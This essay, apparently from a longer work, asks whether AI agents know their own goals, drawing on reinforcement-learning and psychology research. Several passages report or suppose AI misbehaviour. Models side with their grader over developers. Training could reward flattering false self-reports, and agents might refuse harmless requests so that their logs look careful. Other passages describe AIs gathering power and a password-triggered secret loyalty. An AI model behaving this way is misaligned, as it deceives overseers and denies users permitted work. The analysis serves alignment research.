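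The internal reward that serves a designer best can even reverse the designer's preferences. In a simulation by Sorg, a fish is worth 1 to the designer and a worm 0.04, but catching a fish means carrying a worm across the grid without eating it. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn this. If it lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it has too little time left to benefit from what it learned, so the best internal reward strongly rewards worms and strongly penalizes fish. From 26,000 steps on, the best internal reward does the opposite.

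Sorg and colleagues built the foraging worlds to expose particular limits and chose rewards likely to overcome them, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how common they are. They also found a benefit in a standard task they had not designed, swinging up a two-jointed arm, except when the agent's representation of the arm was at its coarsest.

### Finding a better reward also takes computation

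Finding a good internal reward takes effort that a designer could spend on deeper planning instead. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) took this effort into account by building agents with two parts. One part receives the objective reward and searches for a better reward to give the other, which chooses the actions. In a foraging task much like the bird's, these agents did better than ordinary ones when each decision had to take less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time, agents that planned deeply and pursued the objective reward directly did better. The two-part agents also played Othello better than ordinary agents given the same computing time.

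Training might find such rewards without anyone looking for them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. It argues that training may give such a model a proxy, a goal that usually goes along with what training rewards but is easier to pursue. The model then doesn't have to work out how the two are connected each time it acts. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care about food and pain. If people cared only about reproduction, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that this might slightly lower its chances of having children twenty years later.

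This argument predicts that proxies will be more attractive in complicated environments, where they save more work, and when training penalises slow computation. It also requires a fairly stable connection between the proxy and the reward. The paper is theoretical, and a language model may not contain a separate goal that it searches for ways to achieve.

People also choose easier goals for themselves. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) asked 806 people to pick subgoals in networks of connected places. A model that weighs the length of a route against the computation needed to plan it fitted their choices better than rival theories of what makes a good subgoal. A simple rule that favours places lying on many of the shortest routes predicted the choices even better, so people may get most of the benefit of weighing the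 two without doing the calculation.

A subgoal can help people less than it helps simulated agents. Singhi and colleagues gave some of their 302 human participants the subgoal that had greatly helped their simulated farmers. Those participants used fewer resources, and 43% of them finished with a positive score, compared with 32% of the others. But their average score was only slightly higher, 1.33 against 1.23, and the difference was not statistically significant.

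People can usually say what their subgoals are for because they also keep the final goal in mind. Someone who walks to a café because it is on the way to the post office still knows they have a letter to mail. The bird lacks this kind of knowledge, and a model that acquired its proxies in training might lack it too.

### Would "I want food" be a mistake?

If the bird with the best internal reward could talk and described itself in its designer's terms, as wanting food, it would be right about its purpose but mostly wrong about what drives its behavior. Sorg and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and their agents have no self-model.

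Seeking novelty helps the bird find food, but the bird would pursue novelty even when that meant eating less. If one square held an endless supply of worms, a bird that wanted only food would stay there. With the best internal reward, however, the bird would soon wander off, because eating again and again would earn 0.147 per step, while an action it had not taken for ten steps would earn 0.89.

Some useful internal rewards leave the designer's description correct. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave agents a reward equal to the food they found minus a fixed aspiration level. Places without food then gave a negative reward, so the agents moved on to places they hadn't tried. In a world where the food sometimes moved, they collected 2,669 units on average, compared with 840 for agents rewarded only for food. Setting the aspiration level too high made performance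 worse. Subtracting the same amount at every step doesn't change how the agent ranks lives of equal length, so "I want food" would still describe its preferences correctly, though it would leave out how dissatisfied the agent was along the way, if a low reward counts as dissatisfaction.

The description is wrong only when the internal reward changes what the agent would choose. Even then, the internal reward may not be the effective goal. The bird rewarded only for eating rarely ate, so an observer who assumed it was good at getting food would predict its behaviour badly.

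### Inheriting the designer's description

People don't usually explain their appetite by saying that they want to spread their genes. Their ancestors had no written account of what evolution had selected them for, so they couldn't adopt one. Language models have a description of their intended goals in their training text and instructions, and can repeat it without examining their own behaviour. A model might do this because it learned the description before it learned anything about itself. Unlike the shortcut "I want what I should want", this need not save any effort.

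An agent is most likely to keep such a description if training rewards its actions but never checks its explanation of them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives an example in which the only way to light a lamp is to press a button, which always turns it on ten seconds later. A system that wants light and one that wants to press the button will behave the same way. If both had learned to say "I want the lamp on", nothing in their behaviour during training would show that one of them was wrong.

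The agent may also be unable to check the description. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that in the common situation where one party sets a goal for another to learn, the designer may observe more than the agent does. An assistant that "wants users to be better off" but sees only their replies can't directly compare its effect on them with its stated aim.

The two-part agents of Bratman and colleagues suggest another way an agent could be wrong about its own goals. One part has the designer's objective, while the part that acts follows something else. If such an agent could describe its goals and relied on the first part to do so, it would report a goal that was stored inside it but did not directly guide its actions.

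OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a minor case in which training rewarded ChatGPT for something outside its stated aims. Under an optional "Nerdy" personality, the model was instructed to be playful and to promote truth, knowledge and critical thinking. But in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to answers given without the Nerdy instructions. A model that described its aims by consulting its instructions would mention truth and playfulness but not goblins. However, this is a habit of style more than a goal, and it came from a badly designed reward, not from limited computation.

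*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a more serious gap. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the system that scores the model's answers, preferred one coding style while the developers or users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies' behavior showed whose preference the model followed. The models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Late in training, their honesty in a test that tempted them to break a promise also depended heavily on whether they believed the grader rewarded honesty.

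These results show that training can move a model's effective goal away from what its developers intend. They don't show that limited computation was the cause, or that the models described themselves wrongly. A model that follows its grader might also describe itself as doing so. In one example, a model asked for an odd number reasoned that a grader wanted an even one and answered 4.

Training a model on a description of itself can also make the description more accurate. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and states that the document's content directly shapes that behaviour. Where this works, the model's effective goal moves towards the description. But a model that had only learned to repeat the description would give the same account of itself whether or not the rest of its training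 had worked. Even if that account were correct, it would not be grounded, because a self-report is grounded only when it is caused by the process it describes.

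## The view that agents infer their goals from their conduct and can gain from getting them wrong

On the inference view, agents learn what they want mainly by observing their own behaviour. They notice what they did, infer what would explain it, and take the answer as a fact about themselves. An agent that adopts its designer's description of its goals doesn't need to do this. Agents that infer their goals can get them wrong because they guess badly or because they benefit from believing something pleasant or useful, and these errors could occur even with unlimited computation.

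### People explaining choices they did not understand

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

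Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, summarises Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions in three claims. People are often unaware of what causes their behaviour. They report its causes using everyday theories about why people act, so when a report is correct, they have usually inferred the cause rather than observed it. These claims concern the causes of particular acts, so people may still know their general aims. For example, a shopper may be right that she wants good stockings but wrong about why she chose a particular pair.

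The psychologist Daryl Bem had already proposed, in his self-perception theory, that people work out their own attitudes the same way they work out other people's. This fits experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion, some for money and others after a request that is hard to refuse. Afterwards, only the unpaid writers report opinions closer to the essay's. Without money to explain why they wrote it, they may conclude that they partly believe it.

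Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains the same result differently: a clash between what people think and what they have done feels unpleasant, and they change their minds to end the discomfort. Cushman thinks the evidence favours Festinger on two points. People do find the clash unpleasant, and their preferences really change. After choosing between two objects they valued about equally, people rate the chosen one higher and also pick it more often later. If so, an agent's mistaken model of its own goals can become partly true, because the agent starts to pursue the goal it wrongly thought it had.

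People will even explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The participants then held the chosen photograph and explained their choice. In a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. They noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when counting people who later said they had suspected something. Some of those who didn't notice praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

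In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall describe later experiments that found choice blindness in moral and political opinions too. In several studies, accepting and explaining a choice they had not made also moved people's later choices towards it. But some participants defended the false choice and then returned to their original one when asked again, and others said they had no idea why they had made the choice attributed to them.

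### Rationalization as a useful fiction

Cushman asks why evolution would produce minds that invent reasons for their actions and then believe them. He argues that instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do without any reasoning about goals. Evolution, learning and culture shaped these influences, so they contain useful information, but in a form that reasoning can't use. Rationalization puts this information into a usable form, because the person infers the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational and then adopts them.

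A baby that crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back does so by instinct. If the baby then concludes that it pulled back because heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it acted. Cushman calls this conclusion a useful fiction, because heights are dangerous and a child who believes so can plan around them.

The inference has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

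P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

Here *a* is the action, and *d* and *b* are the desires and beliefs that might explain it. The formula multiplies how likely an explanation makes the action by how plausible the explanation was beforehand. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes jumps back from one and wonders if she did it because she believed snakes were dangerous. Before jumping, she would have said there was a 20% chance that she held that belief. She thinks that someone with the belief would jump 90% of the time, and someone without it 10% of the time. She should now give the explanation a probability of 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. She actually had no such belief and jumped by instinct, but if she adopts the belief now, she will be right about many snakes.

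New desires are harder to justify than new beliefs, because habits and reasoning respond to the same rewards. Someone who habitually eats cake should have found out at the first bite that they like it. Cushman answers that habits can reveal good subgoals. A tennis player who always runs to the net after serving may never have thought about why. If she concludes that she was trying to reach the net, she gains a goal she can plan with. She could also come to treat it as something she wants for its own sake.

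Trained behaviour could play the role in an AI system that habit plays in a person. If a version of ChatGPT tried to explain its frequent mentions of goblins by inferring a goal from them, it would conclude that it liked goblins. That conclusion would be a fiction, but it would describe what training had rewarded more accurately than the model's instructions do. Cushman's argument that such fictions are useful depends on instinct, habit and reasoning all ultimately serving biological fitness. For a trained model, the equivalent of fitness is the training reward, so goals it inferred from its conduct would differ from the developers' objective wherever the reward did.

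### Is the fiction useful?

Several commentators accept that people rationalize but deny that it improves their reasoning. Altay and Mercier argue that rationalizing mainly serves to protect a person's reputation. People are less likely to rationalize what they do in private than what they do in public, and when they have to justify a decision, they tend to choose what others will accept. In one study, having to give reasons made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise between two options and participants in the United States less likely to, in line with local values. Altay and Mercier also argue that people go on to act on their rationalizations because an explanation is a public commitment, and breaking it damages one's reputation.

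In reply, Cushman separates self-serving rationalization, which often distorts the truth, from a self-benefitting kind that improves thought and action. Accounts based on keeping up appearances probably explain the self-serving kind, and the theory of useful fictions covers the other. The division is reasonable, but it means that an observer who knows an agent rationalizes can't tell from that alone whether the agent's self-model is informative or only presentable.

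D'Cruz objects that rationalization can multiply errors. A scientist who ignores sound criticism may decide that her colleagues can't grasp her originality. She then uses that belief to plan, and may stick to her course even when her career is at risk. D'Cruz points out that whether rationalization is beneficial on average is an empirical question. Cushman had partly anticipated the objection. If every action came from either good reasoning or a plain mistake, rationalization would only spread mistakes. It helps because other influences on behaviour are also well adapted, and because people can dismiss an obvious misfire, as when someone jumps at a rubber snake without concluding that rubber snakes are dangerous.

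Cushman's reply adds that a good system would hold its most reliable parts fixed and adjust the others to fit. For example, a company merging offices in New York and Los Angeles should move the weaker office to the stronger one's city, rather than move both to Topeka. Cushman leaves for later work the question of how a mind could tell which of its parts are more reliable. Choice blindness seems an especially difficult case for the theory, because the person never made the choice they are explaining and so has no instinct or habit of their own to learn from.

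Dahl and Waltzer think the evidence for rationalization is overstated. In one experiment Cushman cites, researchers falsely told people they had chosen one of two holiday destinations they had rated equally. People then rated that destination higher, but only by 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Cushman also says Fijian mothers avoid certain seafood in pregnancy simply because a norm forbids it, but most of the mothers interviewed for the original study said they believed the food was risky.

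Dahl and Waltzer add that the reasons people give often predict their judgments. In their own research, 81% of participants said it would be wrong to push one person to his death to save five others, and nearly half of these pointed out that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that the victim had tried to kill the five, only 27% called it wrong. Dahl and Waltzer conclude that rationalization is mostly confined to choices between similar options. If they are right, people misread their motives mainly where the compression view also predicts they would, in choices where a mistake does little harm because either option would have served them about equally well.

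Thomas, Sarnecka and Stanford argue that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate. Quilty-Dunn suggests that it protects people's good opinion of themselves, because they might lose the will to act if they saw all their failings clearly. In one experiment, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to think that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. In another, participants who had chosen to give someone electric shocks came to like the victim less, unless the experimenters had just lowered the participants' self-esteem. Those with lowered self-esteem apparently had less need to blame the victim because they had less of a good opinion of themselves to protect.

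### Beliefs about oneself as assets

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *A Cognitive Theory of Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, built a mathematical model of people who benefit from thinking well of themselves. A simple version has four steps:

1. A person senses how much they care about something, such as helping others. They care a lot with probability ρ, and otherwise only a little.
2. They decide whether to do something costly, such as volunteering. It costs less to people who care, because they enjoy it more.
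3. Later, they remember how they felt with probability λ. Otherwise they remember only what they did, and judge themselves by it.
4. They benefit from believing that they care.

Step 3 is essential. Someone who always remembered their true motives would learn nothing about themselves from having volunteered, and could not improve their self-image by doing it. If volunteering has no other benefit, it is worthwhile when

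(1 − λ) × s × [ρ̂(1) − ρ̂(0)] ≥ c

The cost is *c*, and *s* is the value of being certain that one cares rather than certain that one doesn't. After forgetting their motives, a person assigns "I care" a probability of ρ̂(1) if they volunteered and ρ̂(0) if they didn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people care, that the burden of volunteering is 2 for them and 6 for everyone else, that *s* is 10, and that people remember their motives 20% of the time. The left-hand side is then 8 times the difference in belief. Everyone who cares will volunteer, and so will half of those who don't. If none of the uncaring volunteered, volunteering would be perfect proof of caring, worth 8 to them against a burden of 6, so some would start. If all of them volunteered, it would be no evidence of caring. The belief would stay at 60%, worth 4.8, so some would stop. When half of them volunteer,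 60 of every 80 volunteers care, so the belief is 75% and is worth 6, exactly equal to the burden.

The payoff biases people's behavior in this example, where 80% volunteer although nobody would if they had perfect memories or no interest in their self-image. But it need not bias their beliefs, because the people in the model are Bayesian, meaning they update their beliefs correctly on the evidence, and they know that some volunteers are only trying to impress themselves. The table compares them with naive people, who take volunteering as proof of caring. All of the naive people volunteer, since that proof is worth 8 to them.

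| People who have forgotten their motives | Share who really care | Average belief that they care, if Bayesian | Average belief that they care, if naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who care | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Those who don't | 0% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Everyone | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The Bayesian group is right on average. Its members err towards the middle, as does an agent that has few bits to represent itself and falls back on what is typical. Forgetting unflattering motives more often than flattering ones wouldn't change the average either, because a Bayesian who knew about this habit would treat a gap in memory as a bad sign. An agent's self-model will be too flattering on average only if the agent starts with too high an opinion of itself or fails to allow for its own motives. Bénabou and Tirole note that dropping the assumption that people see through themselves would strengthen the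 model's predictions about behaviour.

Whether anyone gains depends on why the belief is valuable. If people simply enjoy thinking well of themselves, Bénabou and Tirole show that being able to influence their own beliefs makes them worse off on average. In the example, they each lose 2.4 by volunteering, and their average opinion of themselves doesn't change.

A wrong belief can help when it makes up for weak willpower. Suppose an hour of piano practice takes 10 units of effort today and brings 12 units of benefit later. Because present effort feels larger than it should, the person experiences it as about 14 units and skips the practice. If they wrongly thought the benefit was 15, they would practise and be better off by 2. A wrong belief can also make the effects of weak willpower worse, as when people who overrate their resistance to disease see less reason to look after a body they already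 neglect.

The model also predicts how people will react when something makes them doubt their view of themselves. With the numbers above, people who start out more than 75% sure that they care don't volunteer, because they have little left to prove to themselves. If something lowers their confidence to 70%, about 93% of them volunteer. Bénabou and Tirole connect this prediction with experiments in which people who believed they had harmed someone became more willing to do a good deed. Bénabou and Tirole also expect people to keep investing in what they have already built up. A farmer may keep putting money into a failing farm because giving up would suggest that farming had never meant much to them.

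### Which way the errors should point

Both views can explain why an agent's picture of its goals is incomplete, but they disagree about what it will leave out. One can express the difference by adding a term to the value of representation:

Value of a self-model = U(π_c) − C(c) + B(c)

The first two terms are the utility of acting on the self-model *c* and the resources needed to hold it. *B(c)* is whatever the agent gains from having that self-model, apart from help in choosing. On the compression view, *B(c)* is zero.

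The agent that buys data gives its largest weights to quality (0.50), price (0.30) and privacy (0.12). If its self-model has room for only two goals, compression should keep quality and price. But if the agent benefits from seeing itself as responsible, it might keep quality and privacy and drop price, which influences its choices much more than privacy does. In the original market, its helper would then gain 0.290 over a coin toss instead of 0.329. The flattering self-model takes up just as much room, so it is worth having only if it brings the agent at least 0.039 in some other way. An agent that is only saving effort should leave out minor goals whether or not they flatter it, but one that benefits from a flattering self-model may leave out a major goal that makes it look bad.

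Gelpi, Cunningham and Buchsbaum argue that resource rationality should count benefits of this kind, such as the sense of belonging people get from sharing their group's beliefs. Counting them would make compression and motivated error two parts of one theory, but the theory would be even harder to refute unless researchers measured the benefits separately.

Errors can also flatter an agent that gains nothing from them. An assistant that dropped a correct answer under pressure, and then looked for a reason to justify this, might decide that the user had persuaded it and that it values being open to correction. That sounds better than wanting approval, but the assistant could reach this explanation without any motive to flatter itself, because rationalizing means looking for good reasons. The tendency of language models to predict better conduct than they show therefore does not establish such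 a motive. A better test would be to change which self-description benefits the agent while leaving its abilities and other conduct alone. The error should change direction if a motive is responsible, and stay roughly the same if the agent is only saving effort or making an honest guess.

### What could play the part of the payoff in an AI system

Training could reward a language model for getting its own goals wrong, even though the model has no obvious need for self-esteem. People who compare a model's answers may prefer an assistant that says it cares about the truth to one that admits to wanting approval. Training on those preferences would favor the agreeable description whether or not it was accurate.

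That would directly shape the model's self-reports. Its goal self-model could remain accurate, in which case the model would be lying. But there are two speculative reasons to expect the self-model to change to match those reports. First, according to a theory of human self-deception that Cushman discusses, people deceive others more convincingly when they believe their own story. Training that rewarded agreeable self-descriptions and penalised signs of insincerity might have a similar effect on a model. Second, keeping both a private and a public account uses more capacity than keeping one, so a model that rarely needed the accurate account for its work might learn only the public one.

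The willpower argument may also have a counterpart in AI agents, which sometimes abandon long tasks too early. If an agent that overestimated its commitment to a task were more likely to finish it, training that rewarded finished tasks would favour the overestimate, even if nobody asked the agent about its goals.

Conflict inside an agent can also make inaccurate beliefs rewarding. *The value of self-deception* (Rosenberg and Eldar, 2026) describes simulated agents in which several processes compete to choose the next action. When the others reject a process's preferred action, that process can still influence the choice by drawing attention to things that change the agent's beliefs in its favour. If this works, the process learns to value the biased attention, and the agent comes to value biased beliefs. The agents also learned to suppress the bias when it became harmful. These simulations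 show that a learning system can come to value inaccurate beliefs without caring about its image, but they concern human behaviour such as procrastination, not an AI system's account of its goals.

Bénabou and Tirole's assumption about memory fits some AI agents well. An agent that works over many sessions often logs its actions but not the computation that led to them, so when it reads the log later, it has to judge itself by its actions. If it also cared how it would appear to itself in later sessions, it might refuse a harmless request so that the log would show it being careful. Training might make it care about this if agents that read a flattering log went on to earn more reward.

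An agent could instead gain from being accurate about its goals. Altay and Mercier's point about commitment applies to any agent whose audience remembers what it said. If overseers compared an agent's conduct with its earlier descriptions of itself, and training penalised the differences, the agent could avoid the penalty by describing itself correctly or by changing its behaviour to match its descriptions. The penalty would work only for conduct the overseers could see.

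## The view that capable agents will come to know their goals

On the discovery view, a capable agent will work out what it wants, because it is good at working things out and has reason to try. Three arguments support this. First, mistakes about its own goals harm an agent more as it plans further ahead and delegates more. Second, an agent may not need a stored self-model if it can simulate a choice and see what it would do. Third, no agent can be competent at a wide range of tasks without accurate models.

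### Why mistakes become expensive

The first argument uses the same cost-benefit reasoning as the compression view. The agent that bought data did best with only two of its five weights in the brief, but that brief covered a single purchase. Suppose the helper reuses the brief. Including a weight still uses resources only once, but the agent now benefits from it at every purchase. Privacy is worth including if the helper will make at least two purchases, delivery speed if it will make at least nine, and ease of use if it will make at least 24. An agent whose self-model guides thousands of decisions should therefore keep details that an agent making a single purchase would leave out.

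Errors about its own goals could be most harmful to an agent that modifies itself or builds a successor. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals unless something counteracts the tendency. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains that an improvement to a system's software keeps benefiting it, but if the change subtly alters its goals, the system will also keep doing harm by its present standards. It therefore has reason to understand itself before changing anything. It also has reason to state its goals clearly, because its designers may have left them buried in an algorithm and later versions will make changes of their own.

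*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI that makes paper clips, builds a more capable successor, and gives it a copy of its own goal. If that goal counts only the clips an AI makes itself, the two AIs will compete for resources, and the successor will win. Before the AI built its successor, "I want more paper clips" would have been a good self-model despite its ambiguity, because an agent working alone never needs to know whether it cares about clips that others make.

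Dealing with other agents might also push an agent to model itself. The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes a chess player who leaves a piece undefended and sees the opponent miss it. The player makes the next move quickly, because a long pause might give the mistake away. This requires the player to model how they look to the opponent. The post argues that training language models to satisfy users creates a similar pressure, so that accurate predictors should learn to anticipate their own actions. This is a better argument that agents will know how their conduct appears than that they will know their goals, since the player could bluff just as well while being wrong about why they play chess.

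### Cheaper responses to high stakes

High stakes favour an accurate self-model only if something makes the agent respond to them. Omohundro points out that economic competition and evolution remove only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, whereas an AI examining its own structure could look for every weakness. Training is more like evolution, because it can correct a mistaken self-model only where the mistake has already lowered the reward. For example, a model that had briefed thousands of helpers on programming tasks might know exactly what it wants from code but have little idea what it wants from a successor.

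Deliberate self-examination could go further, but it also takes resources. Omohundro describes an exception he considers unlikely, in which an agent deletes parts of its goals because they take up a lot of storage and it doesn't expect to use them. If this did happen, an agent with wrong expectations could lose a goal shortly before it mattered.

An agent can also respond to high stakes with caution. Salib argues that an AI has good reason not to improve itself if it can't ensure that the result will share its goals, and expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can solve it. Such an agent would avoid the mistake without learning more about what it wants. Salib assumes that an AI can at least potentially see its final goal, because its designers wrote it down as a function that the AI can copy. A language model has no such function to read, so it has even more reason to be cautious.

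An AI that doesn't know its goals can also keep its options open. The forum post *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* compares an AI unsure of its long-term goals to a person who freezes their eggs because they might want children later. The AI might gather power now because power helps with most goals, and knowing precisely which goal it has would add little at that stage. Penalties for slow computation would also discourage it from stopping to reflect.

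The same post nevertheless expects most misaligned AIs, meaning those that pursue goals coherently and behave very badly in some situations, to know that they are misaligned. They could find out by introspection, by reflecting on their past and likely future behaviour, or by running experiments on themselves. The post's guesses are a 25% chance that introspection fails, a 30% chance that reflection fails, and a 60% chance that humans could learn the AI's goals by experiment while the AI could not. Multiplying these gives a 4.5% chance that a misaligned AI doesn't know it is misaligned but humans could find out. But an AI that is bad at introspection is probably worse than average at reflection too. If reflection failed for 60% of the AIs that couldn't introspect, the result would be 9%. The estimate leaves out cases in which neither the AI nor anyone else understands its goals.

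### Finding out by simulation

A person asked whether they would take a job in Norway may have no stored answer, so they imagine getting the offer and notice how they react. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Looking Inward* that language models can do something similar, which they call self-simulation. For example, a model asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" might internally compute that it would continue with "Fuji" and then report the "u". Its answer would then be grounded in the response it computed.

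Binder and colleagues tested whether models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. They fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples to predict features of its own responses, such as whether a number would be even or whether it would pick the option that brings more wealth. They fine-tuned a second model on the same examples to predict the first. Neither could reason in writing before answering. On six kinds of prompt that neither had trained on, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000.

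Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model relying on a fixed description of itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Other researchers dispute that these models have special access to themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work finding that models predict similar models better, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no greater than this similarity would suggest. This may not matter to an agent that wants to know what it would do, because a simulation can be useful because the simulator resembles its target. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a more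 damaging result. After two small models were trained on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

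Self-simulation also worked only for short responses. The models Binder and colleagues trained did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Llama had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy either. Both Llama and GPT-4o could learn from examples to predict whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama's accuracy was 74.5%, and GPT-4o's was 76.5%.

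An agent that could simulate itself perfectly would still learn only what it would do in a particular case. Binder and colleagues note that models may be able to predict their behaviour in concrete scenarios and still be unable to state their general objectives. Blandfort and Pawar tested descriptions across many contexts and found no sign that the descriptions improve with capability. An agent could simulate many cases and look for a pattern, but the result would depend on which cases it thought of. If the data buyer simulated 100 ordinary purchases, a model of itself as caring only about quality and price would predict about 93 of them correctly, and the buyer could easily dismiss the other seven as noise. It would discover how much privacy can matter to it only if it thought to simulate buying medical records.

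*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* describes a harder case in which an AI has a secret loyalty that only a password activates. No number of simulations would reveal the loyalty unless one happened to include the password.

### What competence requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. It receives goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and its success rate on each goal is at least a fixed share of the best possible rate.

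Their proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can try either to have the door open at most *r* times in 100 presses, or to have it open more than *r* times. If *r* is 10, the second task is the better bet, and if *r* is 50, the first is. A competent agent will switch tasks when *r* is near 30, so anyone who watches it choose can recover the probability from its behaviour. The error in that estimate is at most

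√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *P* is the true probability, *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *δ* is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With *P* at 0.3 and *δ* at 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0068 for goals of 10,001 steps. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If *P* is 0.001, an agent that can handle 101 steps could be off by as much as 0.0047, almost five times the true value. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not learn these probabilities at all.

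The conclusion doesn't seem to depend on every assumption. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their world, or have a narrower range of abilities.

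All of this concerns the environment, not the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues compare their proof with planning, which derives behaviour from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse planning, which derives the goal from behaviour and a model of the world. Their proof derives the model of the world from behaviour and a goal. In the proof, someone else supplies the goal, and the agent needs none of its own.

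Richens and colleagues also stress that the model is present in the agent's behaviour. Its presence there doesn't show that the agent uses the model, or what the agent knows. In the same sense, every agent's behaviour already contains its effective goal, since the effective goal is whatever best predicts its choices. The hard part is extracting the goal in a form the agent can use for planning or explaining.

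Competence might still help indirectly, because an agent with a good model of the world could apply inverse planning to a record of its own behaviour. But as Richens and colleagues note, even optimal behaviour in one environment isn't enough to determine a goal fully, and a limited agent's behaviour is often suboptimal. The simulated bird rewarded only for eating, for example, might conclude from a record of its few meals that it didn't care about food.

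If an agent's plans depend on its own later choices, it may also have to predict those choices to succeed. If something like the theorem held for such predictions, an agent that could carry out long plans would have to know fairly accurately how it usually acts. It could still be wrong about how it would act in rare situations.

### More capacity, but perhaps more complicated goals

By all three arguments, self-knowledge should improve as agents gain computing power. But more capable agents may also have more complicated goals, because they take on more kinds of task and face choices that simpler agents never meet. Their self-knowledge would then depend on their capacity for modelling themselves relative to the complexity of their goals.

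The earlier result about estimating a weight with limited bits can illustrate this. Suppose an agent's goal consists of equally important, unrelated weights, and the agent divides its bits evenly among them. With *R* bits for each weight, the average squared error is 2^(−2R) times what it would be with no information about that particular agent.

| Bits for the self-model | Weights in the goal | Error remaining |
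|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 20 | 25% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% |

Doubling the agent's capacity greatly improves its self-model if its goal stays the same. If the goal also becomes twice as complicated, the improvement disappears, and if it becomes four times as complicated, the agent's self-model is worse than before.

Nobody knows whether this ratio rises or falls in practice. Goals might become simpler as agents improve. Omohundro expects self-improving agents to remove conflicts among their preferences, such as preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, because an agent with those preferences could waste resources traveling in circles. An unlimited agent also gains nothing from an internal reward that differs from the objective, so a designer would have less reason to give a stronger agent a complicated internal reward.

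### Testing whether accuracy follows capacity and cost

The compression and discovery views disagree about what happens when an agent's capacity rises and the complexity of its goal stays fixed. Researchers could test whether the error in its goal self-model falls, and whether it falls first where mistakes have the worst consequences.

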